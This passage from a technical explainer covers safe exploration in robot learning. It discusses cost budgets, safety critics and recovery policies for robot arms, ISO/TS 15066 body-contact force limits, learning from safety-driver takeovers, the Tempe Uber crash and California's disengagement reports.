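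This works if at least one of the models is close to the truth. If each model has a probability p of being close enough, the number of models needed for a probability of at least 1 − δ that one of them is close is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p)

With δ = 0.05, this gives 29 models if p is 10% and 299 if p is 1%. As the robot collects data, the program corrects the models wherever they leave the range that the data support.

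The method also requires each new policy to visit enough uncertain situations. Once no safe policy can do so, exploration stops and the program picks the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

The safety proof again assumes bell-curve disturbances and a known bound on how wrong the initial model can be. It also assumes that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, in every model within that bound. Unlike SOOPER's proof, it doesn't need a smooth cost. A second proof shows that the final policy is nearly as good as any that the learner can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. For example, if the car starts with a safe route to the left of an obstacle and the best route is to the right, the learner may never find the best route, because every route in between may hit the obstacle.

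Vignola and colleagues tested the method on the same kind of race car, starting with 25,000 steps recorded from a safe but mediocre policy. In three runs of 75 episodes each, the car earned more reward than at the start and stayed within its budget. A version that used only the average of the models' cost predictions had higher costs during training.

The car used five neural networks as its models. By the formula, five would be enough only if each had a 45% chance of being close to the truth. The formula also doesn't apply to networks trained this way. The researchers state that their proofs do not cover this version, so the evidence that it is safe on hardware comes from the 225 episodes.

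Both methods limit the average total cost, and both research teams leave constraints on individual states to future work.

### Does a budget license harm?

Vignola and colleagues gave the race car a budget of 15 to allow for minor contact with the tires. That is sensible for tires, but the same mathematics would apply if the obstacles were people. Ray and colleagues write that robots should never injure people while exploring, but they allow 25 unsafe steps per episode. Lagrangian methods make this worse because they lower the penalty for unsafe behavior whenever the robot is safer than the budget requires.

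The reply is that zero expected cost is unattainable when the results of actions are uncertain, which is true under the assumptions of the two 2026 proofs. Disturbances there follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so a disturbance always has some chance of pushing the robot into a danger zone, and the expected cost is above zero whatever the policy does. The methods also need a budget above zero to work. With d = 0, SOOPER's Φ could never be below d, so the backup policy would stay in control forever.

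Li and colleagues use "zero constraint violation" to mean that the expected cost of every policy tried during learning stays within a threshold, so undesired events can still occur. To achieve this, they need to know a policy whose cost is strictly below the threshold. Without one, their method can exceed the threshold during learning, but the total excess stays bounded however long learning lasts.

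Some researchers still set the budget to zero. *SB-TRPO* (2025) does this on the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks and reports each method's "safety probability" next to its reward. It picks out the best rewards only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, which is a low bar for a robot near people.

The reply shows only that the budget can't be exactly zero, which doesn't justify 25, since a probability of one in a million is also above zero. Ray and colleagues argue more convincingly that safety requirements usually have a point beyond which lowering the total no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for time spent near a hot surface, but not for hitting people, because 24 collisions are better than 25.

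A single budget for all undesired events is therefore hard to justify. Safety Gym already computes a separate cost for each kind of object, although the 2019 experiments combined these costs. A designer could allow 25 steps per episode in danger zones but only one collision with a moving object per 10,000 episodes.

Checking such a strict limit takes many episodes. If a robot completes N episodes without a collision, we can be 95% confident only that its collision rate is below about 3/N, so supporting a limit of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 collision-free episodes. A fast simulator can run that many, but the real race car drove only 75 per run, and its policy was changing throughout.

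## Robot arms: limits on contact force with objects and people

In most simulated benchmarks, touching an obstacle counts as an undesired event. That rule doesn't work for a robot arm plugging in a USB connector, because the connector has to rub against the socket. Designers therefore have to separate acceptable from unacceptable contact, usually by where the arm presses and how hard. If the arm works next to people, designers also have to decide how hard it may press on a hand or a face, and the robot industry has a table of limits for this.

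### Learning to plug in a USB connector

In *SEVI*, Shithil and Liu (2026) trained a real arm to pick up a USB connector and insert it into a slot on a computer motherboard. The arm has two cameras and measures the force and torque at its tip. It chooses ten actions a second and has 12 seconds for each attempt. It must stay out of certain regions of the motherboard and must not press too hard.

The undesired event is a yes-or-no label. On the real arm, the label comes from force thresholds, keep-out regions or annotations that mark a failure. In simulation, the program tracks the position of every object, so it can directly detect when an object topples, something collides or the arm leaves its workspace. A force threshold detects less. If a connector bends a pin with too little force to cross the threshold, only an annotation can record it.

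Shithil and Liu also used two simulated tasks. In one, the arm must pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block supported. In the other, it carries a nut to a peg, and the undesired events are dropping the nut, moving it out of reach and jamming it on the peg. A jam is both an undesired event and a task failure.

### Why the count stops at the first violation

The safety critic is a neural network that estimates the risk Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. It learns from the rule

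Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) γ E[Q(s′, a′)]

where c is the cost signal, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor. If the action causes a violation, 1 − c is 0 and the risk is exactly 1. If it doesn't, the risk is γ times the average risk of the next step. In this way, risk spreads backwards from a violation to the actions that led to it.

The factor 1 − c ends the count at the first violation. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the arm jams the connector against the board, pressing too hard for 20 steps. Without the factor, the discounted costs would add up to 12.8, which can't be a probability, whereas with it the risk is 1. Q therefore stays between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability of a violation, with later violations counting for less. As with other yes-or-no signals, a brief knock gets the same score as a two-second crush.

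The discount also affects how early the critic gives a warning. With γ = 0.95, a violation certain to happen in eight steps gives a risk of 0.66, and one in nine steps gives 0.63. Shithil and Liu set the risk threshold for the USB task at 0.65, so at this discount the critic would react to such a violation at most eight steps, or 0.8 seconds, ahead.

### When the recovery policy takes over

Before each action, the program gives control to a recovery policy if the critic's risk estimate is at least 0.65 or its uncertainty about that estimate is at least 0.45. The uncertainty threshold covers actions for which the critic has little data, since a low risk estimate may then be unreliable.

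To measure this uncertainty, the network outputs three more numbers alongside its risk estimate. The uncertainty is β / (ν(α − 1)), where ν is the strength of the evidence for the estimate, and α and β describe how much the training values scatter. For example, if β = 1, α = 3 and ν = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5 and the recovery policy takes over. If ν doubles, the uncertainty drops to 0.25, and the action goes ahead if its risk is low. When Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of 200 recorded runs from an area where insertions fail, the uncertainty fell as the amount of data grew.

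The rule against uncertain actions applies only to uncertainty about danger, so the arm can still explore. If the critic's training data include ample evidence that sliding the connector a millimeter to the left is harmless, the arm can try it even when the learner cannot yet predict whether it will help.

The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings of people steering the arm by remote control from near-failure back to safety. It did not learn by trial and error on the real arm, because mistakes close to a failure are the most likely to break something. In cars that learn with a safety driver, the driver handles recovery.

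SEVI's forerunner, *Recovery RL* (2020), also pairs a task policy with a recovery policy. It balanced successes against violations 2 to 20 times better than earlier methods in simulation and 3 times better on a physical robot. SEVI mainly adds the check on uncertainty.

### Fifteen unsafe events in three hours

Shithil and Liu trained each method on the real arm in three separate three-hour sessions. The table gives the average number of unsafe events per training run and the final policy's success rate on the USB task.

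| Method | Block task, events | Nut task, events | USB task, events | USB task, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | 270 | 450 | 56 | 71% |
| SAC | 298 | 467 | 49 | 61% |
| SAC with a penalty for violations | 281 | 410 | 37 | 70% |
| Recovery policy with an older critic | 220 | 358 | 35 | 68% |
| SEVI without the uncertainty check | 234 | 360 | 32 | 66% |
| SEVI | 154 | 310 | 15 | 83% |

SERL is the real-robot learning system described earlier, and SAC is a common learning algorithm. The older critic estimates risk but not uncertainty, and it switches to the same recovery policy as SEVI. SEVI had 30.0% fewer unsafe events than this method in the block task, 13.4% fewer in the nut task and 57.1% fewer on the real arm. Without the uncertainty check, SEVI did about as well as the older critic, so nearly all of the improvement comes from switching to the recovery policy when the critic lacks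 data.

The arm also learned faster. In one representative session, it reached a success rate of 84% after 175 minutes, compared to 69% with the older critic.

These are good results, but 15 events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes. The critic also recognized only 57% of the unsafe runs when the scene had distracting objects and rearranged cables, down from 82% in familiar conditions. Shithil and Liu do not claim that the method guarantees zero violations.

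The counts also exclude everything before online learning began. The researchers used 50 failed runs and 50 successful ones to set the thresholds, and training the critic required examples of failure. Plain SERL caused 56 unsafe events in a whole session, so a laboratory that trains one arm once may see as many failures with SEVI as without it. The preparation is worthwhile if people can stage the failures gently, or if many arms can use the same critic.

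### Pushing cans of unknown weight

In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) studied a robot arm that can cross a table of containers only by pushing some of them aside. The containers look identical but differ in weight and balance, so the arm has to learn during the task how each one reacts to being pushed. The undesired event is a container tipping by more than 18 degrees. The robot is given this limit but has to work out which pushes would exceed it.

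It learns this with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at an untried point from measurements nearby. The model also gives a standard deviation σ, which grows with distance from the data. The robot treats a position as safe if

m + βσ ≤ 23

where m is the predicted danger score and β sets the safety margin. The score is the tipping angle plus up to 5 points for closeness to the container, so a score of 23 corresponds to 18 degrees when the robot is touching it. The closeness points make the score rise gradually before contact, which suits the model. Since a push may not go as planned, the program checks the range of positions where the robot might end up as well as the intended one.

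The program records where the robot was relative to the container, because the container moves when the robot pushes it and measurements tied to places on the table would soon be useless. It keeps a separate model for each container and uses the worst prediction.

In 55 simulated trials, a version that ignored the randomness of pushes broke the limit 51% of the time and reached the other side 36% of the time. The full method broke the limit in 3.6% of trials and succeeded in 82%. When the researchers set it to assume more randomness, it never broke the limit but succeeded in only 76%. They also tested it on a real arm with a spatula, using Pringles cans filled with rocks and packing foam. The arm got through two layouts without tipping any can too far, whereas a robot that headed straight for the goal knocked cans over. Two layouts are too few to estimate a failure rate.

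Whether the 18-degree tilt limit keeps a container from falling over depends on the container's center of mass. The simulated containers are 20 cm tall with a radius of 5 cm. If the weight is evenly distributed, such a container falls over at about 27 degrees. If its center of mass is 16 cm above the base, it falls over at 17 degrees, before it reaches the limit. An open cup of coffee would spill at an even smaller angle, but spilling is a hazard only for some objects.

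The program also relaxes its safety margin when the robot gets stuck, lowering β by 1% at a time to a minimum of 1.45. The robot therefore takes the most risk on the hardest tables. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve, a position that only just passes at the minimum setting has a 7% chance of being over the limit.

### Limits for each part of the body

A robot can learn how far a can tips by pushing it, but designers use published limits, not trial and error, to set how much force it may apply to a person's wrist. The best-known limits are in ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), usually called ISO/TS 15066, which covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Under one option it describes, power and force limiting, a robot may touch a person as long as the force and pressure stay below the limits for that part of the body.

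The table shows some of these limits as they appear in DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers.

| Body region | Pressure limit when clamped (N/cm²) | Force limit when clamped (N) | Increase for a free impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 110 | 65 | none |
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | none |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | doubled |
| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | doubled |
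| Forearm and wrist | 180–190 | 160 | doubled |
| Hand and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | doubled |
| Thigh and knee | 220–250 | 220 | doubled |

A body part is clamped when it is stuck between the robot and something else. In a free impact, it can move away. Tissue tolerates a short load better than a long one, so both limits are twice as high for a free impact as for clamping, except at the head.

Every contact has to stay within both the force limit and the pressure limit. A padded arm spreads its force over a large area, so the pressure on the skin stays low even when the force is high enough to hurt the tissue underneath. A narrow edge can exceed the pressure limit with only a small force.

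Regardless of these numbers, DGUV says that the workplace layout should prevent contact with the head, and that the robot must never touch the eyes or larynx. It also says that a trapped person needs a way to get free, such as a switch that releases the robot's brakes, because an ordinary emergency stop would lock the brakes.

The limits are now part of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the standard's 2025 edition with the 2011 edition, which mentioned power and force limiting but gave no details. The 2025 edition puts the 2016 values, unchanged, in an annex that is only guidance, but the binding text refers to that annex and requires the company that installs the robot to measure forces and pressures. Hartmann and colleagues expect this to make even simple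 installations more expensive, and suggest that simulations could eventually replace much of the measuring.

The 2025 edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application". An arm that is harmless with a soft gripper can be dangerous with a blade, so whether people can safely work beside it depends on more than the robot itself. The standard excludes settings that the public or non-working adults can enter (ISO, 2025).

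### From a force limit to a speed limit

The force of a collision depends partly on what the robot hits, so a designer can't simply program a force limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, show how to turn the force limit into a speed limit.

Their model treats the robot as a mass m_R moving at speed v and the body part as a mass m_H at rest. The flesh between them acts as a spring with stiffness k. The force is highest when the spring is most compressed, which happens when both masses are moving at the same speed. Since momentum is conserved, that speed is m_R v / (m_R + m_H). By then, the two masses together have lost kinetic energy of

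½μv², where μ = m_R m_H / (m_R + m_H)

and μ is called the reduced mass. The spring has stored this energy, and a spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives

F = v√(μk)

so the highest permitted speed is the force limit divided by √(μk).

Take a Franka Panda, a common research arm, that hits someone's forearm. ISO/TS 15066 counts half the arm's moving mass plus its load, which Zanella and colleagues put at 5.545 kg for an arm carrying nothing. The forearm counts as 2 kg, because part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. Its stiffness is 40 N/mm, or 40,000 N/m, and the force limit for a free impact is 2 × 160 = 320 N. Then

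μ = 5.545 × 2 / 7.545 = 1.47 kg

v = 320 / √(1.47 × 40,000) = 1.32 m/s

which is close to walking speed.

Since μ can never exceed the mass of the forearm, the formula would allow even a robot of unlimited mass to hit the forearm at 1.13 m/s. This is because the model covers the collision only up to the moment of greatest compression. A heavy robot keeps moving afterwards and can push the person over, which DGUV rules out separately.

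Counting half the moving mass is also a rough approximation, because the mass a person feels depends on the arm's posture and the direction of the blow. For the Panda, the approximation usually gives a lower speed limit than the more exact calculation, but it permits too high a speed in postures where the arm is effectively heavier than assumed. This is a particular problem with a learning robot, which may settle on postures nobody planned for.

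### Clamping and sharp tools

A forearm lying on a table can't move away when the robot comes down on it. In the model, m_H becomes infinite, so μ rises to the robot's full 5.545 kg. The force limit also drops to 160 N, so the permitted speed falls to 0.34 m/s.

For clamping, ISO/TS 15066 lowers the force limit but leaves the forearm's mass at 2 kg, which gives a speed limit of 0.66 m/s. Zanella and colleagues argue that this calculation may underestimate the danger. In their model, a robot moving at that speed would press on a trapped forearm with 311 N, almost twice the force limit. The model leaves out the motors, which can keep pushing after contact, so the robot needs a separate limit on its motor force or torque.

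For sharp tools, the pressure limit is stricter than the force limit because the contact area is small. The largest force it permits is the pressure limit times the contact area. For the forearm muscle, with a limit of 180 N/cm², this is lower than the force limit when the area is below about 0.9 cm². If the arm is holding a USB connector whose metal rim touches the skin over 0.1 cm², the largest permitted force is 18 N.

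| Contact | Force limit | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|
| Forearm, free to move | 320 N | 1.32 m/s |
| Forearm, clamped | 160 N | 0.34 m/s |
| Forearm, free to move, hit by the rim | 36 N | 0.15 m/s |
| Forearm, clamped under the rim | 18 N | 0.04 m/s |
| Face, clamped | 65 N | 0.10 m/s |

The two rows for the rim apply the pressure limits beyond the conditions tested. The limits come from tests with a 14 mm square block with rounded edges, and a thin rim or a blade injures skin in a different way. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked at a conference in 2016 whether a force-limited robot that handles a knife is acceptable. The model doesn't apply to blades, so the designer would have to cover the knife or keep people away from it.

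The USB connector also shows why one force threshold can't protect both objects and people. Suppose it takes 30 N to push the connector in. If a finger is caught between the rim and the board, the same 30 N over 0.1 cm² produces a pressure of 300 N/cm², which reaches or exceeds the limit for every part of the hand. The arm's force sensor registers 30 N in both cases, so a threshold that allows the insertion would also allow the injury, unless a camera or another sensor can distinguish a finger from a slot.

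Better sensing would also let robots move faster. A robot that can't detect which body part it might hit has to stay at or below 0.10 m/s, the limit for a clamped face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that it could go more than ten times as fast if its sensors showed that it could hit only an arm or torso that is free to move.

### Pain, injury or any touch

The pressure limits are based on the onset of pain, and the force limits on very slight injury. For the pressure limits, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed on 29 points of the body in 100 volunteers until it began to hurt. The limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the volunteers had first felt pain at or below that pressure. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications. According to DGUV, they mark the onset of injuries below grade 1 (minor injury) on the Abbreviated Injury Scale.

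Researchers at the Fraunhofer IFF institute and their partners tested clamping and impacts on 112 people for *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*. They used a hand-cranked press for clamping and a pendulum for impacts, and increased the load until it caused slight pain. On medical advice, they didn't test the neck muscle. Men and women had different thresholds in some parts of the body, so a single limit protects some workers better than others. All the volunteers were of working age, and the researchers excluded anyone with a relevant health condition. Such data are little help in judging how much force is safe for a child or a frail person.

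The 2016 specification stated that its values were expected to change, but the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 kept them. People still disagree about what the limits should prevent.

Zanella and colleagues defend pain as a cautious criterion because it starts before injury does. Researchers can also measure pain in volunteers without injuring them, but it is subjective and varies from person to person.

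Injury thresholds vary less than pain thresholds, and using them to set limits would let robots work faster. But most of the injury data come from dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which are more useful for studying broken bones than bruises. Workers might also reasonably object to a robot that causes them pain every day, even if it never injures them.

The strictest option is to forbid any unwanted contact. The Fraunhofer researchers interpret ISO/TS 15066 as treating every unintended contact as a hazard, but as unacceptable only if it exceeds the onset of pain. A complete ban would be hard to apply because a stationary robot would violate it whenever someone walked into it.

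For a robot that is still learning, the pain threshold is the most sensible limit on the force of a single contact, but limiting each contact isn't enough. Zanella and colleagues point out that existing standards do not address the strain from sustained or repeated loading. A learning robot repeats its movements often, so it could bump the same wrist a hundred times a day at 90% of the limit and pass every time. A separate limit on the number of unwanted touches, however light, would catch this.

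## Cars that learn with a safety driver: the human takeover as the event

On the robot arm with the USB connector, a recovery policy took over when the next action looked too risky. In a car that learns on a real road, a safety driver can do this job by watching from behind the wheel and taking control when the car seems to be going wrong. If the designers treat this takeover as the undesired event, they don't have to define bad driving, because the safety driver judges it.

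### 250 meters of private road

*Learning to Drive in a Day* (Kendall, Hawke et al., 2018) used this idea to teach a real car to stay in its lane. Another team had trained a real car in 2007, but its reward measured how far the car strayed from a GPS-recorded path, which someone had to supply first.

The 2018 car was a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric vehicle weighing 500 kg. The learner received the image from one camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was the forward speed, and an episode ended when the driver took over, so the learner received more reward by driving further without a takeover. The driver acted as the backup policy, stepping in when the car had left its lane and could no longer recover by itself, but a person could still save the situation. The only limit the researchers wrote down was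 a speed of 10 km/h, and exceeding it also ended the episode.

A takeover carried no penalty. It only cut off future reward, as a fall does for the humanoids in *STRIDE*. The learner estimated the value of an action with

Q(s, a) = r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the policy's next action and d is 1 if the episode ends and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the learner was short-sighted. At a constant speed v, driving forever is worth 10v, and driving for n more steps before a takeover is worth 10v(1 − 0.9ⁿ). If the car chooses ten actions a second, a takeover one second away lowers the value by 35%, but one 2.2 seconds away lowers it by only 10%. At 10 km/h the car covers about 6 meters in that time, which was enough on an empty lane. On a motorway it would cover more than 60.

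To explore, the car added random noise to its actions. The noise x carried over from one step to the next:

x′ = x + θ(μ − x) + σε

Here μ is the average that the noise returns to, θ sets how fast it returns, σ sets the size of the random changes and ε is a random number from a bell curve. Large, slow swings let the car try more situations, but small swings that soon die away are easier for the driver to anticipate. Kendall and colleagues therefore had to balance what the car could learn against what the driver was comfortable with.

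The table shows the best result for each policy on the 250-meter road.

| Policy | Training | Meters per takeover in the test | Takeovers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| Learned from raw images | 35 episodes, 37 minutes | 143.2 | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 episodes, 15 minutes | no takeover | 0 |

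The most successful learner drove only 195.5 meters in training. That is about 18 meters per episode, less than the car managed by driving straight ahead. After each episode, the driver took about ten seconds to steer the car back to the middle of the road. This is much easier than lifting a humanoid robot, as long as the driver has taken over in time.

Some takeovers had nothing to do with bad driving. Most often, another motorist wanted to use the road. The driver could then choose a task called "undo", which restored the learner to its state before the episode. Otherwise, the car would have learned to avoid whatever it was doing when the other vehicle appeared. The driver therefore decided both whether to take over and whether the car was to blame.

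Kendall and colleagues saw two weaknesses in this reward. A car can reduce takeovers by avoiding difficult maneuvers, such as right turns in Britain, which cross oncoming traffic. Takeovers also become rarer as the car improves, so it has less to learn from.

### How a takeover becomes a lesson

In the 2018 experiment, the car learned from a takeover only that something had gone wrong. Newer methods also learn from what the person does after taking over.

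Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, trained two small robots this way. A person watches the robot with a joystick in hand. When the person steps in, the program stores both the action that the robot was about to take, aₙ, and the action that the person took instead, aₕ. It then adjusts its value estimates to make this sum as small as possible:

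(Q(s, aₕ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aₙ) + 1)²

The person's action ends up with a value near 1 and the robot's with a value near −1. If the robot was about to drive into a pedestrian and the person braked, braking scores 1 in that state and driving on scores −1. There is no other reward. All actions, including those that the person left alone, also take on value from what follows them:

Q(s, a) ← γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

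The policy learns to choose actions with high values and, where the person was in control, to copy the person directly.

If the second formula is taken literally, the robot learns to get out of dangerous situations but not to avoid them. Once braking has a value of 1, the action that brought the robot close to the pedestrian gets a value of γ, just below 1, because a good action was still available afterwards. In Kendall and colleagues' method, by contrast, a takeover lowers the value of the actions that led to it.

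With this method, a four-wheeled delivery robot learned to drive along a corridor with obstacles and people after only 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervised driving. In 20 trials of each kind, it got past fixed obstacles 85% of the time and past a walking person 90% of the time, and it stopped all 20 times for someone who suddenly stepped in front of it. A policy that only imitated people, with about the same amount of human data, succeeded 50%, 45% and 60% of the time in the same tests. But stopping 20 times out of 20 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%, which would be far too high on a sidewalk.

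Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used the same scores of 1 and −1 on a self-driving vehicle at Tianjin University. Their method, H-DSAC, estimates a range of possible values for each action instead of a single number. The vehicle practiced on campus roads among pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic for 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, or 2.8 hours. For the first 10,000 steps, it drove close to randomly and the safety driver took over often. Takeovers then became less frequent, rose again at around 50,000 steps when the vehicle met more complicated traffic, and fell once more. By 80,000 steps, after 2.2 hours, it could complete the route without help. It also handled a second route it had not trained on, including a busy intersection.

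The researchers counted collisions in a simulator, where a person supervised the car with a steering wheel and a screen. H-DSAC had a collision cost of 32 during training, while SAC, which learns without a supervisor, had a collision cost of about 7,900. SAC trained for twenty times as many steps, but its collision cost per thousand steps was still about twelve times as high, at 7.9 compared with 0.64 for H-DSAC. Much of this difference presumably came from the supervisor, who drove 30% of the time. A person who drove for the whole 50,000 steps had a collision cost of 23, so even constant human control did not prevent every collision in the simulator.

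### Two drivers, one car

Takeovers depend on the road as well as the car. They became more frequent at 50,000 steps in Tianjin, but the traffic had also become harder, and there is no sign that the policy had become worse.

The number of takeovers also depends on the driver. Suppose that in 100 km a car drifts more than 30 cm from the middle of its lane 20 times, and on 4 of those occasions would drift more than 60 cm if nobody stopped it. A cautious driver who takes over at 30 cm records 20 events, while a relaxed driver who waits until 60 cm records 4. The car is the same, but by this measure it looks five times safer with the relaxed driver.

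A cautious driver, who takes over early, may still train the car better. In Kendall and colleagues' simulator, ending episodes early led to a better policy. A company that uses the same takeovers to train its cars and to report on their safety therefore has a conflict, because taking over early improves the training but makes the safety figures look worse.

The cautious driver's record also doesn't show what would have happened without the takeovers. In the example, the car would have corrected 16 of the 20 drifts by itself, but all 20 takeovers look alike in the log. Engineers can replay each one in a simulator to see how it might have ended, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts the behavior of the car and everyone around it.

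A takeover need not involve danger. In their simulated tests, Peng and colleagues replaced the human driver with a trained driving program, which took over whenever its own policy gave the learner's action a probability below 0.05. This rule detects actions the program would be unlikely to take, and those actions may be safe. The program itself crashed in about 10% of its episodes.

Driving that nobody interrupts is just as hard to interpret. Peng and colleagues treat the actions that a person leaves alone as acceptable. This assumption is reasonable when an alert researcher is supervising for seven minutes in a corridor, but not when the person is looking elsewhere.

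### Tempe, March 18, 2018

One evening, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Raji and Dobbe (2024) discuss the crash in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, using the findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US. The car's software did not identify the pedestrian, who was crossing away from a crosswalk. The operator behind the wheel was there to take over in such a case but was distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip.

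The NTSB also found an "inadequate safety culture" at Uber, where managers could check afterwards how operators had behaved but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe emphasize this finding most. The failure required both the operator's distraction and the missing checks, since the checks existed to catch that kind of distraction.

Takeovers alone could not have revealed the problem, because a distracted operator takes over less often than an attentive one. A dangerous trip can therefore have fewer takeovers in its log than a safe one. If the car had learned from the Twizy's reward, it would have received the full reward for every meter up to the collision.

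This problem gets worse as the car improves. The Twizy's driver had to watch a very bad car for 15 minutes, with something going wrong every 18 meters. An operator who supervises a fairly good car for a whole shift may see nothing go wrong for hours, and has much less reason to keep watching. The shortage of takeovers weakens the training signal and also makes the operator who supplies it less attentive. A developer who relies on takeovers therefore needs a separate measure of the operator's attention, and someone to review the results.

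### California's disengagement reports

California used takeovers as a public measure of self-driving technology for more than a decade. From 2014, companies testing such cars on its roads had to report every year how often the automated system disengaged, usually because a test driver took control. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) release *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the last annual release before the rules changed, covers the year to November 2025.

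Under the legal definition, a takeover counted as a disengagement only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). For cars without a driver, a disengagement counted if safety required someone to switch the system off. Nearly half of the nine million test miles were driven with nobody in the driver's seat to take over. Companies did not have to report disengagements for cars in commercial service.

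Outsiders used the reports to rank companies. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, pointed out that the robotics company Nuro had recorded 244 disengagements in 2025, up from 103 the year before. Nuro drove 157,561 miles in 2025, so that is one disengagement every 646 miles. The DMV rightly warned that the reports were not designed for such comparisons. A company gets a worse figure if its drivers are cautious or its cars practice on difficult streets. A public ranking also gives companies a reason to tell safety drivers to wait longer before taking over, which they should not do.

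The state at first planned to collect more of this data. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA, 2024) welcomed a draft that would have made the reports monthly. The companies opposed any expansion, and in December 2025 the DMV proposed to drop the reports. The new rules replaced them on April 28, 2026.

California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the disengagement reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had told the department that many disengagements were routine or precautionary and did not indicate a system failure, and the department agreed. Companies must now report takeovers only when the test driver was responding to a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", a malfunction that prevents the system from reliably doing its share of the driving on a sustained basis. These monthly reports give the time, the place and a plain-language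 description of the cause. Companies must also report, among other things, hard braking and driverless cars that get stuck in traffic.

The old rule's legal definition did not cover routine deactivations, although the DMV describes the rule as covering every deactivation. A driver who switched the system off to park for lunch had nothing to report. The doubtful cases came from the word "required", because a test driver has perhaps a second to decide whether safety requires a takeover. A careful company will report the cases it is unsure about.

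The table applies both definitions to four invented takeovers.

| Takeover | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| The driver parks for lunch | No report | No report |
| The driver brakes for a cyclist whom the car had already detected | Report if safety required it | No report |
| The car does not recognize a pedestrian, and the driver brakes | Report | Depends on whether the company calls this a malfunction |
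| A laser sensor fails, and the driver takes over | Report | Report |

The third row is the Tempe crash as it would have gone with an attentive operator. Every sensor and computer may be working as designed when the software misjudges one person on one street. A company could treat that as a software malfunction, or it could argue that the system still drives reliably on a sustained basis and leave the takeover out.

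San Francisco's officials objected on similar grounds. In June 2025, before the DMV had proposed to drop the reports, SFMTA (2025) asked it to keep publishing them so that independent researchers could study trends. In its December letter, SFMTA (2025) did not necessarily oppose a replacement, but called the new term "entirely subjective" and perhaps even more problematic than "disengagement". It asked to see the reporting templates to check whether they would make the term more precise. Years earlier, when the state first allowed tests without a driver, Consumer Watchdog had defended the old reports because, together with crash reports, they gave the public "a window into the state of self-driving technology".

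The DMV was right that the number of disengagements is a poor measure of safety, but the new rule removes some of the most informative takeovers along with the trivial ones. A requirement to report every takeover that probably prevented a collision, with a recording of the seconds before it, would have excluded the routine cases and kept those in the third row of the table.

### Is road testing exploration?

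Raji and Dobbe argue that harm counts as a failure of safe exploration if it arises while a system is learning, including while a company collects its training examples. Uber paid test drivers to log thousands of miles to develop its models, and Tesla trained its models on data from customers' cars. They write that both companies were in effect testing an unfinished product in public, and that pedestrians and other drivers shared the risk.

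A company could reply that its cars do not explore. The Twizy added random noise to its steering and updated its policy after almost every episode, whereas a commercial test car can run fixed software that always picks the action it rates best. Engineers can then improve that software using recorded drives and simulation, where dangerous actions hurt nobody. If most of the learning happens this way, a takeover on the road amounts to finding a fault during product testing, like finding one in new brakes.

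This reply is correct about individual actions. If the software is fixed and adds no noise, the car never swerves just to see what happens. But the company does not fully know how a new version will behave in traffic. It puts the version on the road partly to find out, and uses the results to shape the next one. This is trial and error in which each trial is a whole policy, even if a round takes weeks and the Twizy's took little more than a minute.

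California's permit rules also treat road miles as a source of information that companies cannot get elsewhere. Under the 2026 rules, a company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a driver, or a heavy truck for 500,000 miles, before it can apply to test without a driver. Simulated miles do not count towards either total.

Even if road testing counts as exploration, the methods used for robot arms and drones may not make it safe. A filter that blocks dangerous actions can protect people only if the software detects them, and in Tempe the software had not identified the pedestrian. The remaining protections were the operator and the managers who were supposed to check on the operator.

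Tesla's customers had even less supervision. On May 7, 2016, a Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, drove into the side of a truck near Williston, Florida. The system had not distinguished the white truck from the sky. The driver could have braked at any time, but the NTSB found that he had relied too much on the automation and did not understand its limits. Autopilot monitored his attention by tracking how he handled the steering wheel, which the NTSB concluded was not an effective way to keep a driver engaged.

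## Robotaxis on public roads: what counts as a crash or a near miss

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, usually with nobody behind the wheel. Without a safety driver there are no takeovers to count, so regulators and researchers mostly count crashes. They still have to decide whether a scratched bumper counts as a crash, and whether a car can be in a crash without touching anything.

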